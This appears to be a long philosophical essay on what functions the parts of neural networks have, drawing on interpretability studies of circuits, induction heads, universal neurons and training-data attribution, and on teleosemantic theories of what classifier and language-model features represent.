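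One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark. Each step in the circuit has a fairly clear job: detecting the opening mark, recording whether it is single or double, and copying that information to the place where the quotation ends.

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits could do the tasks without the rest of the network, and that removing only the circuits severely impaired the network's performance on those tasks. This is strong evidence that the circuits have causal roles. They arguably have selected-effect functions too, because the limit on nonzero weights makes connections compete for places, much as they did when Ramanujan and colleagues selected connections from a random network. A connection in one of these circuits probably kept its place because it reduced the loss more than some other connection would have.

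*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers have an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model used for comparison. Weights that take part in several circuits are harder to describe, since they may contribute differently to each.

The main difficulty is that people don't normally use sparse models. They need far more computation than ordinary models to reach the same performance, and their parts are simple partly because the training method forces them to be. They show that a network can have parts with distinct jobs if training rewards it, but an ordinary network with the same loss may divide the work quite differently. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with "bridges" that convert activations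 between them. A bridge can help translate a part of the sparse model into a direction in the ordinary model. But the ordinary model was trained first, so the sparse part's training history can't explain why that direction is there.

### When several explanations fit

A clear explanation of a network may not be the only one. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation and check it. The networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR. Méloux and colleagues found non-uniqueness at every stage:

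- several different circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour;
- a single circuit could have several interpretations;
- several different algorithms could match what happened inside the network; and
- a single algorithm could match different sets of directions.

Parts of a network can have functions even if several circuits can each do the same task. A person can live with either kidney alone, yet both kidneys have the function of filtering blood. Several incompatible interpretations of one part are a bigger problem.

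A network that computes XOR with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this happens. Let the inputs $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1, and let

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,a+b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,a+b-1), \qquad s = h_1 - 2h_2 .$$

If exactly one input is on, $s$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0, so a threshold of 0.5 always gives the right answer. The second neuron detects when both inputs are on. The first neuron's values are 0, 1 and 2, so it could be counting the inputs that are on. It could also be detecting whether at least one is on, and the difference between 1 and 2 might not matter.

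An experiment on the finished network supports both interpretations. If we replace the first neuron's 2 with a 1, the score for two active inputs falls from 0 to −1. Both scores are below the threshold, so the network still gives the right answer. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this kind of ambiguity may be acceptable if an explanation is only meant to predict or control what a network does. The ambiguity matters more when we assign the neuron a function, because counting inputs and detecting whether any are on would set different standards for malfunction.

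Here, the training history could settle the question. If training minimised the squared difference between $s$ and the correct answer, then when both inputs were on, a first neuron that output 1 would have produced an error of 1, while one that output 2 would have produced none. Training would therefore have favoured a neuron that counts the inputs that are on, even though the finished network's answers don't depend on whether it counts them.

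## Which parts exist because of what they do, and which effects are by-products?

Knowing what a part does in a finished network isn't enough to know why it is there. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, criticised researchers who examine only the final network and then tell a plausible story about what its parts are for. A structure might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it was useful only earlier in training. It might be a side effect that never helped. Or it might have been a step towards something else, as light-sensitive cells were towards complex eyes. Saphra repeated in a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine that seemingly important structures in language models may be vestigial.

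Removing a vestige can harm a network, so ablation doesn't always identify vestiges. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra explains that a vestige may have become entangled with other parts that cancel its output. Suppose a network's score should be 1, and three parts contribute 1, 0.8 and −0.8. Silencing the second part lowers the score to 0.2, so that part looks essential. Silencing the second and third together leaves the score at 1, so the network needs neither. Weight decay would eventually remove such a pair, because both can shrink together without changing the score, but training may end first.

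Saphra therefore recommends repeating an analysis on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages of training. She adds that causal claims require interventions, not just observations of these stages.

### Parts that appear in network after network

When unrelated animals evolve similar eyes, biologists often take the convergence as a sign of selection, because chance is an unlikely explanation. Image classifiers show a similar convergence, with curve detectors like those in InceptionV1 recurring in other networks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) cites this finding, reports that some features of vision networks also appear in brains, and then looks for convergence in language models.

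"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compared five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different random weights. For each neuron in one version, the paper found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated most closely with it over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With so many candidates, some matches will look good by chance, so the paper subtracted the best correlation obtained from random mixtures of neurons. A neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and a chance level of 0.2, for instance, has an excess correlation of 0.6.

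Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, the threshold for calling a neuron universal. In the smaller GPT-2, the share was about 4%. Most universal neurons had fairly clear interpretations. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own neurons.

Convergence is only moderate evidence of a selected-effect function. An effect can be universal and still be a by-product, like the thumping of hearts. Some features may also recur because networks share an architecture or data. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) proposes that a reliable method should distinguish such artefacts from features that training produced. A neuron that appears in only one network may still have a function there, because another network may distribute the same computation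 differently across its neurons.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training. They appeared early and became more common, and over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, so they have causal roles. A selected-effect function also requires that they persist because of those roles, which remains to be shown.

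### Neurons that are expensive to keep

Weight decay helps distinguish useful parts from by-products, because weights normally stay large under it only if they reduce the error enough. Universal neurons typically had large weights, which is some evidence that they were useful.

Gurnee and colleagues also used weight size to search for important neurons. Most of those with the largest weights were uninteresting and simply responded to the start of a text. But the neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights in one model was puzzling, because it barely favoured any next token over any other, and it was in the last layer, so it had no later neurons to influence.

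Gurnee and colleagues think this neuron controls the model's confidence. Before a transformer scores the possible next tokens, it rescales its activations to a standard size. The neuron adds a large amount of activity in directions that hardly affect the scores. The rescaling then shrinks everything else, which brings the scores closer together without changing their order.

A simple case shows how this could lower the loss. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and is right 90% of the time. If it always gives its choice a probability of 0.99, its average loss is

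$$-0.9\ln 0.99 - 0.1\ln 0.01 \approx 0.47 .$$

If it lowers the probability to 0.9, the average loss falls to about 0.33, although it makes exactly the same choices.

When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at higher values, the model's output probabilities became more even, and the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. The loss rose if the model had been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident. These results show that the neuron has a causal role. A selected-effect function is plausible too, because training penalizes the neuron's weights. But Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases where higher activation accompanied greater confidence, so the neuron may do something more complicated.

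Gurnee and colleagues were also surprised by how many neurons seemed to be duplicates, including 105 that responded to the start of a text. Some of these might have been vestiges, but very few had nearly identical weights. The researchers therefore thought it more likely that the neurons respond differently to rarer features, or that they make partly independent errors that average out. If their errors average out, each neuron contributes something, even if removing one makes little difference.

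### Separate parts for faces and objects

Researchers can also compare parts that serve different tasks within one network. Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained a single network to recognise both faces and objects, and found that separate parts served the two tasks. Those parts have different causal roles, and their separation is also some evidence of selection, since the network could have used the same parts for both.

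A stronger test would be to train the same network on objects alone. If the face part no longer formed, its usefulness for recognising faces would help explain why it exists. If it still formed, it would exist for another reason, and training on faces would only have put it to use, much as feathers existed before animals used them to fly.

### How an induction head works

Attention heads allow more direct tests, because researchers know in some detail what certain heads do. In a language model, an attention head collects information from earlier tokens and adds it to the activations at the current token. Consider the sequence A 0 B 1 A. A reader who notices that 0 followed the first A may expect another 0. Two heads in successive layers can make the same prediction:

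1. A previous-token head in the earlier layer records at each token which token came just before it. At 0, it records A.
2. At the final A, an induction head in the later layer looks for a token with A in its record, and finds 0.
3. The induction head copies 0 to the output.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how these heads form. They trained a small transformer with two layers of attention heads on sequences like this one, with pictures of handwritten characters in place of the letters. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorising them was useless.

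At first the network learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which made it right half the time. Its accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99% as the induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues measured a head's strength by how much more it attended to the correct label than to the wrong one. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree, and Head 3 was the strongest.

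Silencing Head 3 lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and silencing any one of the other seven heads had almost no effect. Yet Head 3 could solve about 98% of the sequences with all the others silenced, and the other seven together did about as well without it. The heads' contributions add up, so silencing one has little effect while the others remain, even if that head can solve most sequences alone.

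Singh and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting weights, with only one second-layer head switched on in each run. Each head could learn the task alone, so the network didn't need several induction heads, but it learned faster with all eight. The researchers suggest that the heads may compete to reduce the loss, and that Head 3 became the strongest because it learned fastest.

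There is a good case that a single induction head has a function on both accounts. It copies the correct label, and training strengthened it because this copying lowered the loss. The other heads probably have the same function, since each reduced the error that remained while it was learning. Removing any one of them from the finished network has little effect, but a head can be selected during training without being necessary at the end.

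### Holding one part fixed during training

The sudden rise in accuracy could suggest that training had not shaped the induction circuit until that moment. Singh and colleagues tested a different explanation with a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they held some of the network's activations at the values a working part would produce and let the rest of the network learn. They took inspiration from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists control nerve cells with light.

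To see what clamping can reveal, suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and works only as well as their product:

$$L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=(1-abc)\,bc .$$

If all three strengths start at 0.1, the push on $a$ is only about 0.01. Clamping $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises it to 0.9, 90 times as strong. Without clamping, the loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops quickly as the parts strengthen one another, whereas with clamping it falls smoothly from the start.

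The real network behaved similarly. Providing perfect attention to the previous token barely changed the shape of the loss curve. Providing everything the first layer does shortened the drop from 200,000 training steps to about 75,000. When everything except copying was provided, the loss fell smoothly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the network learns three parts of the circuit together: one that records the previous token, one that finds the match, and one that copies the label.

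They could also slow the learning of two of these parts separately. More kinds of character made matching, but not copying, harder to learn, while more labels made copying, but not matching, harder. Treating the induction circuit as one unit would hide this difference.

The circuit also has the sender and receiver structure that Christie and colleagues described in biology. The record of the previous token is presumably no use until a later head reads it, so its selected-effect function depends on that head. Clamping can't show which part came first in ordinary training, because it supplies a finished partner from the start. But it shows that a part can learn gradually even when the network's performance changes suddenly.

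### Suppressing attention to grammar

Researchers can also intervene by changing the loss to penalise a structure. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When "nests" is hidden in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "builds" and another to "ugly". Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

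In ordinary training the pattern appeared abruptly, together with a steep fall in the loss. Only afterwards did the model become good at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues then trained other models with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \times (\text{attention between grammatically related words}).$$

A positive $\lambda$ penalises the pattern, and a negative one rewards it. Penalising it throughout training prevented the more complex grammatical abilities from developing and made the model worse at predicting hidden words. Rewarding it throughout training helped early on but led to a worse model later.

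Models in which a penalty suppressed the pattern for only the first 3,000 steps performed better at 100,000 steps than ordinary models, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. If the penalty lasted too long, the pattern failed to recover and performance suffered. Chen and colleagues suggest that the pattern competes with another strategy, learned at around 6,000 steps, and that delaying the pattern gives this other strategy a chance to develop.

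These experiments show that the pattern matters for learning grammar, which ablating a finished model can't show. They don't show that supporting grammar is the pattern's function. Gradient descent responds only to the current loss, so grammatical abilities that appeared later can't explain why the pattern first formed. It more likely formed because attending to related words immediately helped the model predict hidden ones. Once the grammatical abilities had developed and were also lowering the loss, they could have helped maintain the pattern.

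The penalty also discourages attention to grammatically related words whatever purpose that attention serves, so it may suppress useful behaviour that has nothing to do with grammar. On the selected-effect theory, the best-supported function of this attention is therefore to use related words to predict a missing one. The experiments provide weaker evidence that it has a causal role in the finished model, because a structure can be necessary for learning but unnecessary afterwards.

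### Heads that take over when others are silenced

Some attention heads in GPT-2 small have their most striking effect only when researchers damage the network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". It traces the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others reduce attention to that name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

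When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads that don't normally copy the name started copying it. These backup heads resemble spare parts, which suggests that their function is to stand in for name movers that fail. But name movers don't normally fail completely, so training may never have rewarded the backup heads for standing in.

Dropout would change this conclusion. If training had regularly zeroed some or all of the name movers' output, a head that took over would have lowered the loss on those steps, and backup would be a plausible selected-effect function. Gurnee and colleagues report dropout in the GPT-2 models they studied, but those were replications of OpenAI's models, and the dropout they describe applied to the output of the neuron layers. Their report therefore isn't evidence that training ever forced the heads in GPT-2 small to compensate for one another.

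Redundancy isn't evidence of dropout either, since Singh and colleagues didn't use dropout and their network still learned several heads that could do the same job. However, those heads all worked at the same time, whereas the backup heads were largely inactive until researchers silenced other heads.

A third possibility is that name movers respond weakly to some ordinary sentences, and backup heads lower the loss by helping with those, even without dropout. Researchers could look for such sentences in the training text and check whether the backup heads become active on them. If the heads do, their function could be to compensate for weak name movers, and their response to ablation would be an extreme case of this.

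Some apparent repair doesn't require backup. Wang and colleagues found two heads that reduce the score of the name they attend to, and suggested that these help keep the model from being too confident. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the score for "Mary", other parts add 1, and a suppressing head subtracts half of the total, leaving 2. Without the name movers, the other parts still add 1 and the suppressing head subtracts 0.5, leaving 0.5. Removing a contribution of 3 has lowered the score by only 1.5. This looks as if the network repaired half of the damage, but the suppressing head subtracts half of the total in both cases.

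In this example, restraining confidence could be the head's selected-effect function, and softening the effect of an ablation would be a by-product. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers have questioned whether "self-repair" is the right description, since ablation puts a network in conditions it wasn't trained for. On the causal-role account, whether an effect counts as a function depends on the capacity researchers want to explain. Backup heads help explain how GPT-2 withstands ablation, but they explain much less about how the intact model finds "Mary".

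### Parts that lose their old use

Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found that neurons selective for particular classes are important early in training and much less so later. This resembles the emu's wings. An early benefit could explain why the neurons became selective, but on Godfrey-Smith's modern history view it isn't enough to give them a present function. They might still have one if their selectivity still makes a small contribution that keeps them from changing.

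The result also helps interpret Leavitt and Morcos's finding that networks can do well even when training penalises class selectivity throughout. If selective neurons mainly help a network early in training, a network without them may learn the same things in another way and reach similar accuracy.

In the small network that Singh and colleagues studied, the first-layer heads helped early in training by sending information straight to the output. By the end, removing that direct connection lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. But the heads, as a group, had become useful in another way, because several of them recorded previous tokens for the induction heads. So a part can look vestigial if we examine only one of its effects.

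### Tracing heads to training examples

A more direct way to investigate why a part exists is to find the training examples that shaped it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads in the Pythia language models. They first estimated how much each training example contributed to a head's development. If $L(z)$ is the loss on example $z$ and $f$ measures how well the head does its job, the estimated influence is

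$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\mathsf T} H^{-1}\,\nabla f .$$

The gradients cover only the head's own weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. Without the curvature, the formula compares the direction in which a training example pushes the weights with the direction that improves $f$. Suppose a head has two weights, and raising the first improves $f$ at a rate of 1 while raising the second improves it at a rate of 0.5. A training example that pushes the weights by 0.2 and 0.1 improves $f$ by about $0.2\times1+0.1\times0.5=0.25$. One that pushes them by −0.1 and 0.2 leaves $f$ unchanged, because the two effects cancel.

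Chen, Luo and Pan then tested these estimates by retraining four models with between 14 million and 160 million parameters. While the induction heads were forming, they removed or repeated the most influential examples, which made up at most 10% of the total. Removing these examples delayed or held back the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect.

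Many of the influential examples were very repetitive, such as computer code, database entries, and the meaningless string "AczgAczgAczgAczg". An induction head is useful on such text because what followed a token before will often follow it again. Examples that influenced one induction head also influenced the others, but had much less effect on other kinds of heads.

This is unusually good evidence for a selected-effect function. The heads became stronger because of examples on which their copying lowered the loss, and the experiments changed how often those examples occurred. The selection pressure came from repetition throughout the training text, and no small set of examples was essential. Removing or repeating the most influential examples mainly changed how fast the heads formed, and they eventually reached similar strength either way. They also kept developing when the researchers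 ignored 95% of the examples for a period.

Chen, Luo and Pan also measured in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts a token when it has a lot of earlier text to use. It improved when induction heads formed sooner and got worse when they formed later. This supports the idea that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but repetitive text could also have affected other parts that use earlier text. The researchers acknowledge that such hidden causes are possible. Their influence estimates also leave out indirect effects, such as when an example improves a previous-token head, which then helps an induction head.

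Chen, Luo and Pan also tested synthetic examples. They used a language model to identify patterns in the influential text and write programs that generated more text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the smallest model's induction score from 0.432 to 0.485 by the end of the training period they studied. The same patterns also worked in the larger models. These results make it less likely that the heads depended on the subject matter of particular documents, and suggest that repetition mattered instead.

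### How a part responds to a change in the data

Retraining a model for every part and every kind of text would be far too expensive. Baker and colleagues proposed a cheaper measure called susceptibility. It estimates how a part would respond if a certain kind of text became slightly more common in the training data. To calculate it, they make many small random changes to the part's weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low. For a token $y$ after the text $x$, the susceptibility of part $C$ is

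$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L),$$

where $\phi_C$ is the increase in overall loss caused by changing the part, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, and $L$ is the overall loss. The covariance is positive if changes that do more damage overall also tend to do extra damage to the prediction of $y$.

Suppose three changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on the final 0 in "A 0 B 1 A 0" by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Subtracting the overall rise from the rise on that token gives 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The covariance between these differences and the overall rises is about 0.027. The susceptibility is the negative of this, about −0.027, which suggests that the head helps to predict the 0. If the changes instead lowered the loss on that token by the same amounts, the susceptibility would be positive, which suggests that the head normally makes the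 0 harder to predict.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a transformer with 3 million parameters, then looked for the main patterns in how the heads responded to different tokens. The strongest pattern was common to all the heads and seemed to reflect where words begin and end. The second separated the heads in the known induction circuit from the rest, and did so in all four networks they trained from different starting weights.

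That second pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. It still matched a circuit that earlier researchers had found by other means, which is impressive for such a small signal. But without that earlier work, it would have been harder to tell that the pattern identified a circuit.

Susceptibilities fit the modern history view better than they fit theories about a part's origin. They describe how a part would respond to different data at one point in training, which is evidence about what might be maintaining it but not about why it first appeared. They also rest on a statistical model of the weights near the trained values, and the path gradient descent actually took may have been quite different.

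Two later papers develop the idea. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups tokens by how a model's parts respond to them, and notes that earlier studies had established the method only for very small language models. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to relate changes in the data to changes in a model's structure. The evidence for a selected-effect function would be much stronger if researchers could use susceptibilities to predict which data would produce a given part, and then confirm the prediction by training.

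Such measurements are hard to apply to large models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied Pythia-1B. They found that a standard way of making the random changes could move weights by several times their own size and alter the model's predictions. The results then no longer describe models with weights close to the trained ones, so Ji and colleagues kept the changes small enough to preserve the model's predictions.

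Researchers used a task in which the model has to close nested brackets in the right order, and identified the circuit for it by intervening on the model. At each of 154 checkpoints, they measured how sharply the model's predictions changed when they slightly moved the weights of each attention head or block of neurons. If a part matters more to the task, small changes to its weights should change the predictions more. A part's importance to the task and the model's sensitivity to its weights did tend to change together, with a typical correlation of 0.51, but largely because the whole model was changing in the same way.

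Some of their other measurements were more specific to individual parts. But even these describe how tightly a part's weights are tied to the model's current predictions, correct or not, so they would also pick up a by-product that affects the predictions. To find out whether training keeps a part because of one of its effects, researchers still have to change how much that effect lowers the loss and see whether the part changes in response.

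## Could a part's function settle what it represents?

Wentworth and Petersen turned to functions so they could say that a network has made a mistake. If part of an image classifier responds to every horse and to every cow at night, its response to a cow is a mistake only if the part represents "horse" and not "horse or cow at night".

The simplest theory of representation is that a state represents whatever causes it, which makes such mistakes impossible. The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained in 1987 why this theory fails, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with a woman called Joan who mistakes a small fox for a cat. The fox causes the same belief in her that cats usually cause, so the theory implies that the belief means "a cat or a small fox is there" and is therefore true. In the same way, the cause of any error becomes part of what the state represents,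 which philosophers call the disjunction problem.

Better statistics don't help. Suppose 1,000 pictures include 100 of horses and 10 of cows at night, and the part responds to exactly those 110. When it responds, there is a 91% chance that the picture shows a horse and a 100% chance that it shows either a horse or a cow at night. Mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, is 0.42 bits between the part's responses and "horse", and 0.50 bits between its responses and "horse or cow at night". A researcher who picks the label that best fits the responses will therefore pick "horse or cow at night".

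Teleosemantics is the theory that what a state represents depends on what it has the function of tracking. On this theory, misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction. If you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat, your state is aimed at the paper but has the content "cat". In the same way, the classifier's part could be aimed at a cow and still have the content "horse", as long as its function is to indicate horses.

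### When training never separated the two cases

Whether the part has that function depends on the training pictures. Suppose they included no cows at night. A version of the part that responds only to horses and a version that also responds to cows at night would then have the same activations on every training picture, so they would contribute equally to reducing the error. Weight decay might favour one version for having smaller weights, but that has nothing to do with horses. The same problem would arise with Sober's toy if every ball were either small and green or large and red, and nobody knew how the holes worked.

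One reader of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue raised this objection about brains. If none of your ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never acted against responding to one. Your response to a cow at night is also no more accidental than your response to a horse you have never seen before, since both are side effects of responses to earlier animals that helped your ancestors.

The answer changes if cows at night did appear in training:

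| Cows at night in the training pictures | Effect of training on the response to them | Content this supports |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Either one |
| Some, with the label "cow" | Weakens it | Horse |
| Some, with the wrong label "horse" | Strengthens it | Horse or cow at night |

The second row is the best case for teleosemantics, because training worked against the response to cows but didn't completely remove it. But if another part cancels the mistake, as the darkness neuron did in the earlier example with fur and hooves, the two parts work well together, and the response is harder to call a malfunction.

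So the selected-effect theory allows for malfunction here only where the training data separated the two cases. A researcher with the data can check this by searching it for pictures of cows at night, or by retraining the network on different pictures.

### What does the frog represent?

Philosophers have argued about the same problem using the example of a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. Suppose all such things in its pond are flies. The frog's visual system might then have the function of detecting flies or of detecting small, dark, moving things, and Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle which.

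Fred Dretske had already raised a related problem, using the example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets point them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. That looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested that a creature represents something determinately only if it can keep learning new ways of detecting that thing. This requirement would exclude a classifier whose weights no longer change. It would also seem to exclude innate perception, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

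Millikan looks at whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. The state's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that led selection to preserve it. The frog's tongue-snapping mechanism fed earlier frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the state means "frog food". In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau gives the example of monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. A call is true when the behaviour it prompts helps them survive, such as when a leopard is near for the first call or an eagle for the second.

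In a classifier, the obvious consumer is the readout. During training, the part's response helped the readout produce the right answer when the picture showed a horse. No cow at night contributed to that success, so "horse" explains it and the rest of the disjunction adds nothing to the explanation. This is a good reply to the objection about missing data.

The same reasoning can also make the content too specific. Flies that carried a disease didn't help earlier frogs, so perhaps the frog's state means "food that isn't infected". Likewise, if every horse in training stood in daylight, the part might represent horses in daylight. Millikan replies that a state can't have such specific content unless the system producing it is sensitive to the difference, and the frog's eyes can't detect infection. But the classifier's part isn't sensitive to the difference between horses and cows at night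 either. If its insensitivity to daylight keeps "in daylight" out of its content, it is unclear why that content should still exclude cows at night.

Karen Neander accepts a more modest content. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what the system was selected for responding to, and a system can't have been selected for a sensitivity it never had. The frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so the state means something like "small, dark, moving thing". Errors are still possible, since a frog with brain damage may snap at an experimenter's hand. But if our part responds to a certain outline, it makes no error when it responds to a cow at night with that outline.

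The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called the kimu, which have a brain state that responds to red. They like being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Selection favoured the state only because it kept them safe. Millikan accepts that the state represents the absence of predators, while Neander's theory implies that it represents red.

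The anglers' fingers in Brendel and Bethge's tench photographs are a real case of the same kind. A feature that responds to the fingers represents tench by Millikan's reasoning and fingers by Neander's. If it responds to an empty hand, its response is therefore an error on Millikan's account but not on Neander's. A researcher who wants to know when the classifier will go wrong needs to know both that the feature responds to fingers and that the classifier uses it to identify tench. I don't see what else there would be to discover that could settle which of the two is the true content.

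Some philosophers accept this kind of indeterminacy. Bergman (2021) compares it to vagueness and thinks it is harmless in the frog's case, partly because there are good reasons to think it doesn't extend to human beliefs.

### Predictions and later corrections

Another reader of the dialogue proposed ignoring history and looking at what a state leads an observer to expect. Suppose you see a dark shape, your "horse" state becomes active, and you switch on a torch. If you confidently expected a horse but see a cow, you were wrong. If you thought brown fur and black-and-white patches were equally likely, then "horse or cow at night" describes your state accurately and you made no mistake.

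This works well for a network that makes further predictions. Suppose a video model must predict what will appear when the light comes on. If it gives "horse" a probability of 0.95 and a cow appears, its loss is about 3.0. If it gives each animal 0.5, its loss is about 0.69 whichever appears. A researcher can activate the part artificially and see which of these predictions the network makes. A simple image classifier offers much less to test, since it gives one answer and makes no further predictions.

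The proposal also judges the model's whole prediction rather than the part's response. If the rest of the model responds to the darkness by lowering its confidence, the prediction may be fine even though the part responded exactly as it would to a horse. A prediction can also be wrong only if something determines what it is supposed to predict. A video model's loss compares the prediction with the next frame, so the standard still comes from training.

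Another suggestion was to define a part's function by the selection it will face in the future. If you mistake a cow for a horse, and stop responding to such shapes as horses after a friend corrects you, then on this view your earlier response was a malfunction. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, develops a more careful version. He argues that theories based on past learning face a dilemma. If a state represents only what it perfectly matched during learning, the theory has no realistic account of errors, because learners make mistakes all the time. If a weaker correlation is enough, the state is correlated with many things at once, and the theory doesn't determine which of them the state represents.

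Buckner proposes that a state represents whatever it tends to track better over time as the system learns from its own failed predictions. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse can walk closer, notice the horns and learn from the surprise. That correction gives us a reason to say the state was about horses all along, even if it never becomes perfectly reliable.

A classifier whose weights no longer change has no such future, but researchers could still ask what a correction would do. Suppose the classifier gives a cow at night a probability of 0.8 of being a horse, and our part has a readout weight of 0.5. With the label "cow", the slope of the loss with respect to the part's activation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so a training step would weaken the response. With the label "horse", the slope is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1, so a step would strengthen it. The result depends on which label the researcher supplies.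 If two companies downloaded the same network and corrected it in opposite ways, the same response would be a malfunction in only one copy. Buckner avoids this by requiring that the system detect its own errors, so his theory applies to agents that keep learning and not to most image classifiers.

### What do a language model's features track?

For language models, the corresponding question is whether a part that responds to text about horses represents horses or only patterns in text. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's activations refer to objects in the world and can be true or false. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that current models have trouble meeting the theory's requirement of a suitable selection history. It holds that features in a model that has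 only learned to predict text represent statistics about which words and phrases tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects these features towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of the model's outputs.

Suppose 90% of the texts on some subject repeat a popular mistake and 10% give the correct answer. A model that gives the mistake a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.33, while one that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 2.08. Training therefore favours parts that track what people write, even when it is false. If fine-tuning then rewards answers that human raters approve of, and the raters make the same mistake, the model again does better by repeating it. If the raters know the correct answer, fine-tuning pushes the model towards it, but only because the raters believe it.

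Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the opposing view in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), they argue that fine-tuning trains a model to match its outputs to the state of the world, which may give it functions that involve the world. They also suggest that a model might acquire such functions from the text it receives while in use. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, replies that the model's selection history is connected to the world only through the human raters. He adds that teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures that had to find food and escape danger, and that it loses that credibility when systems are selected for how adequate their language is.

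I don't think an indirect connection can be the whole problem. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* points out, people also talk about many things that they know only through other people's words. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, for example. A part's function can also be a means to something else. The heart's function is to pump blood, even though pumping is a means of supplying tissues with oxygen. If tracking which horse in a story is lame helps a model predict the rest of the story, then tracking the lame horse could be a part's function, even though the loss measures only how well the model predicts the text.

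But a popular mistake plays the same role for the language model as the cow at night does for the classifier. Where what people write differs from what is true, training on text favours what people write, which supports the ICML paper's claim for those subjects. On most subjects, though, the two agree closely enough that training can't distinguish them, so what the features represent remains unsettled. It doesn't follow that they represent only statistics. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise treats it as a real empirical possibility that models trained only on text represent things in the world, though it holds that resemblance between a model's internal structure and the world isn't enough on its own.

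Image classifiers have a milder form of the same problem. People labeled their training images, so training selects for detecting whatever those people would call a horse.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can be competent in matters that concern the world, at least when it comes to understanding, without representations directed at the world. If so, a language model's correct answers to questions about horses aren't by themselves evidence that any of its parts represents a horse.

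### Functions from designers and users

A hammer has the function of driving nails because people make and use it for that, not because of natural selection. A classifier is also an artefact, so perhaps its parts get their functions from people's intentions.

However, nobody had any intentions about the parts. Hurshman (2024), in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, argues that the components of opaque networks have no functions of this kind, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. Someone who fits a spring in a pump believes that it will close the valve, but nobody had a comparable belief about our part, which training produced. On this view, the classifier malfunctions when it labels the cow a horse, but the part neither succeeds nor fails. What the engineers knew and wrote down makes it easy to check whether they had such a belief about a part.

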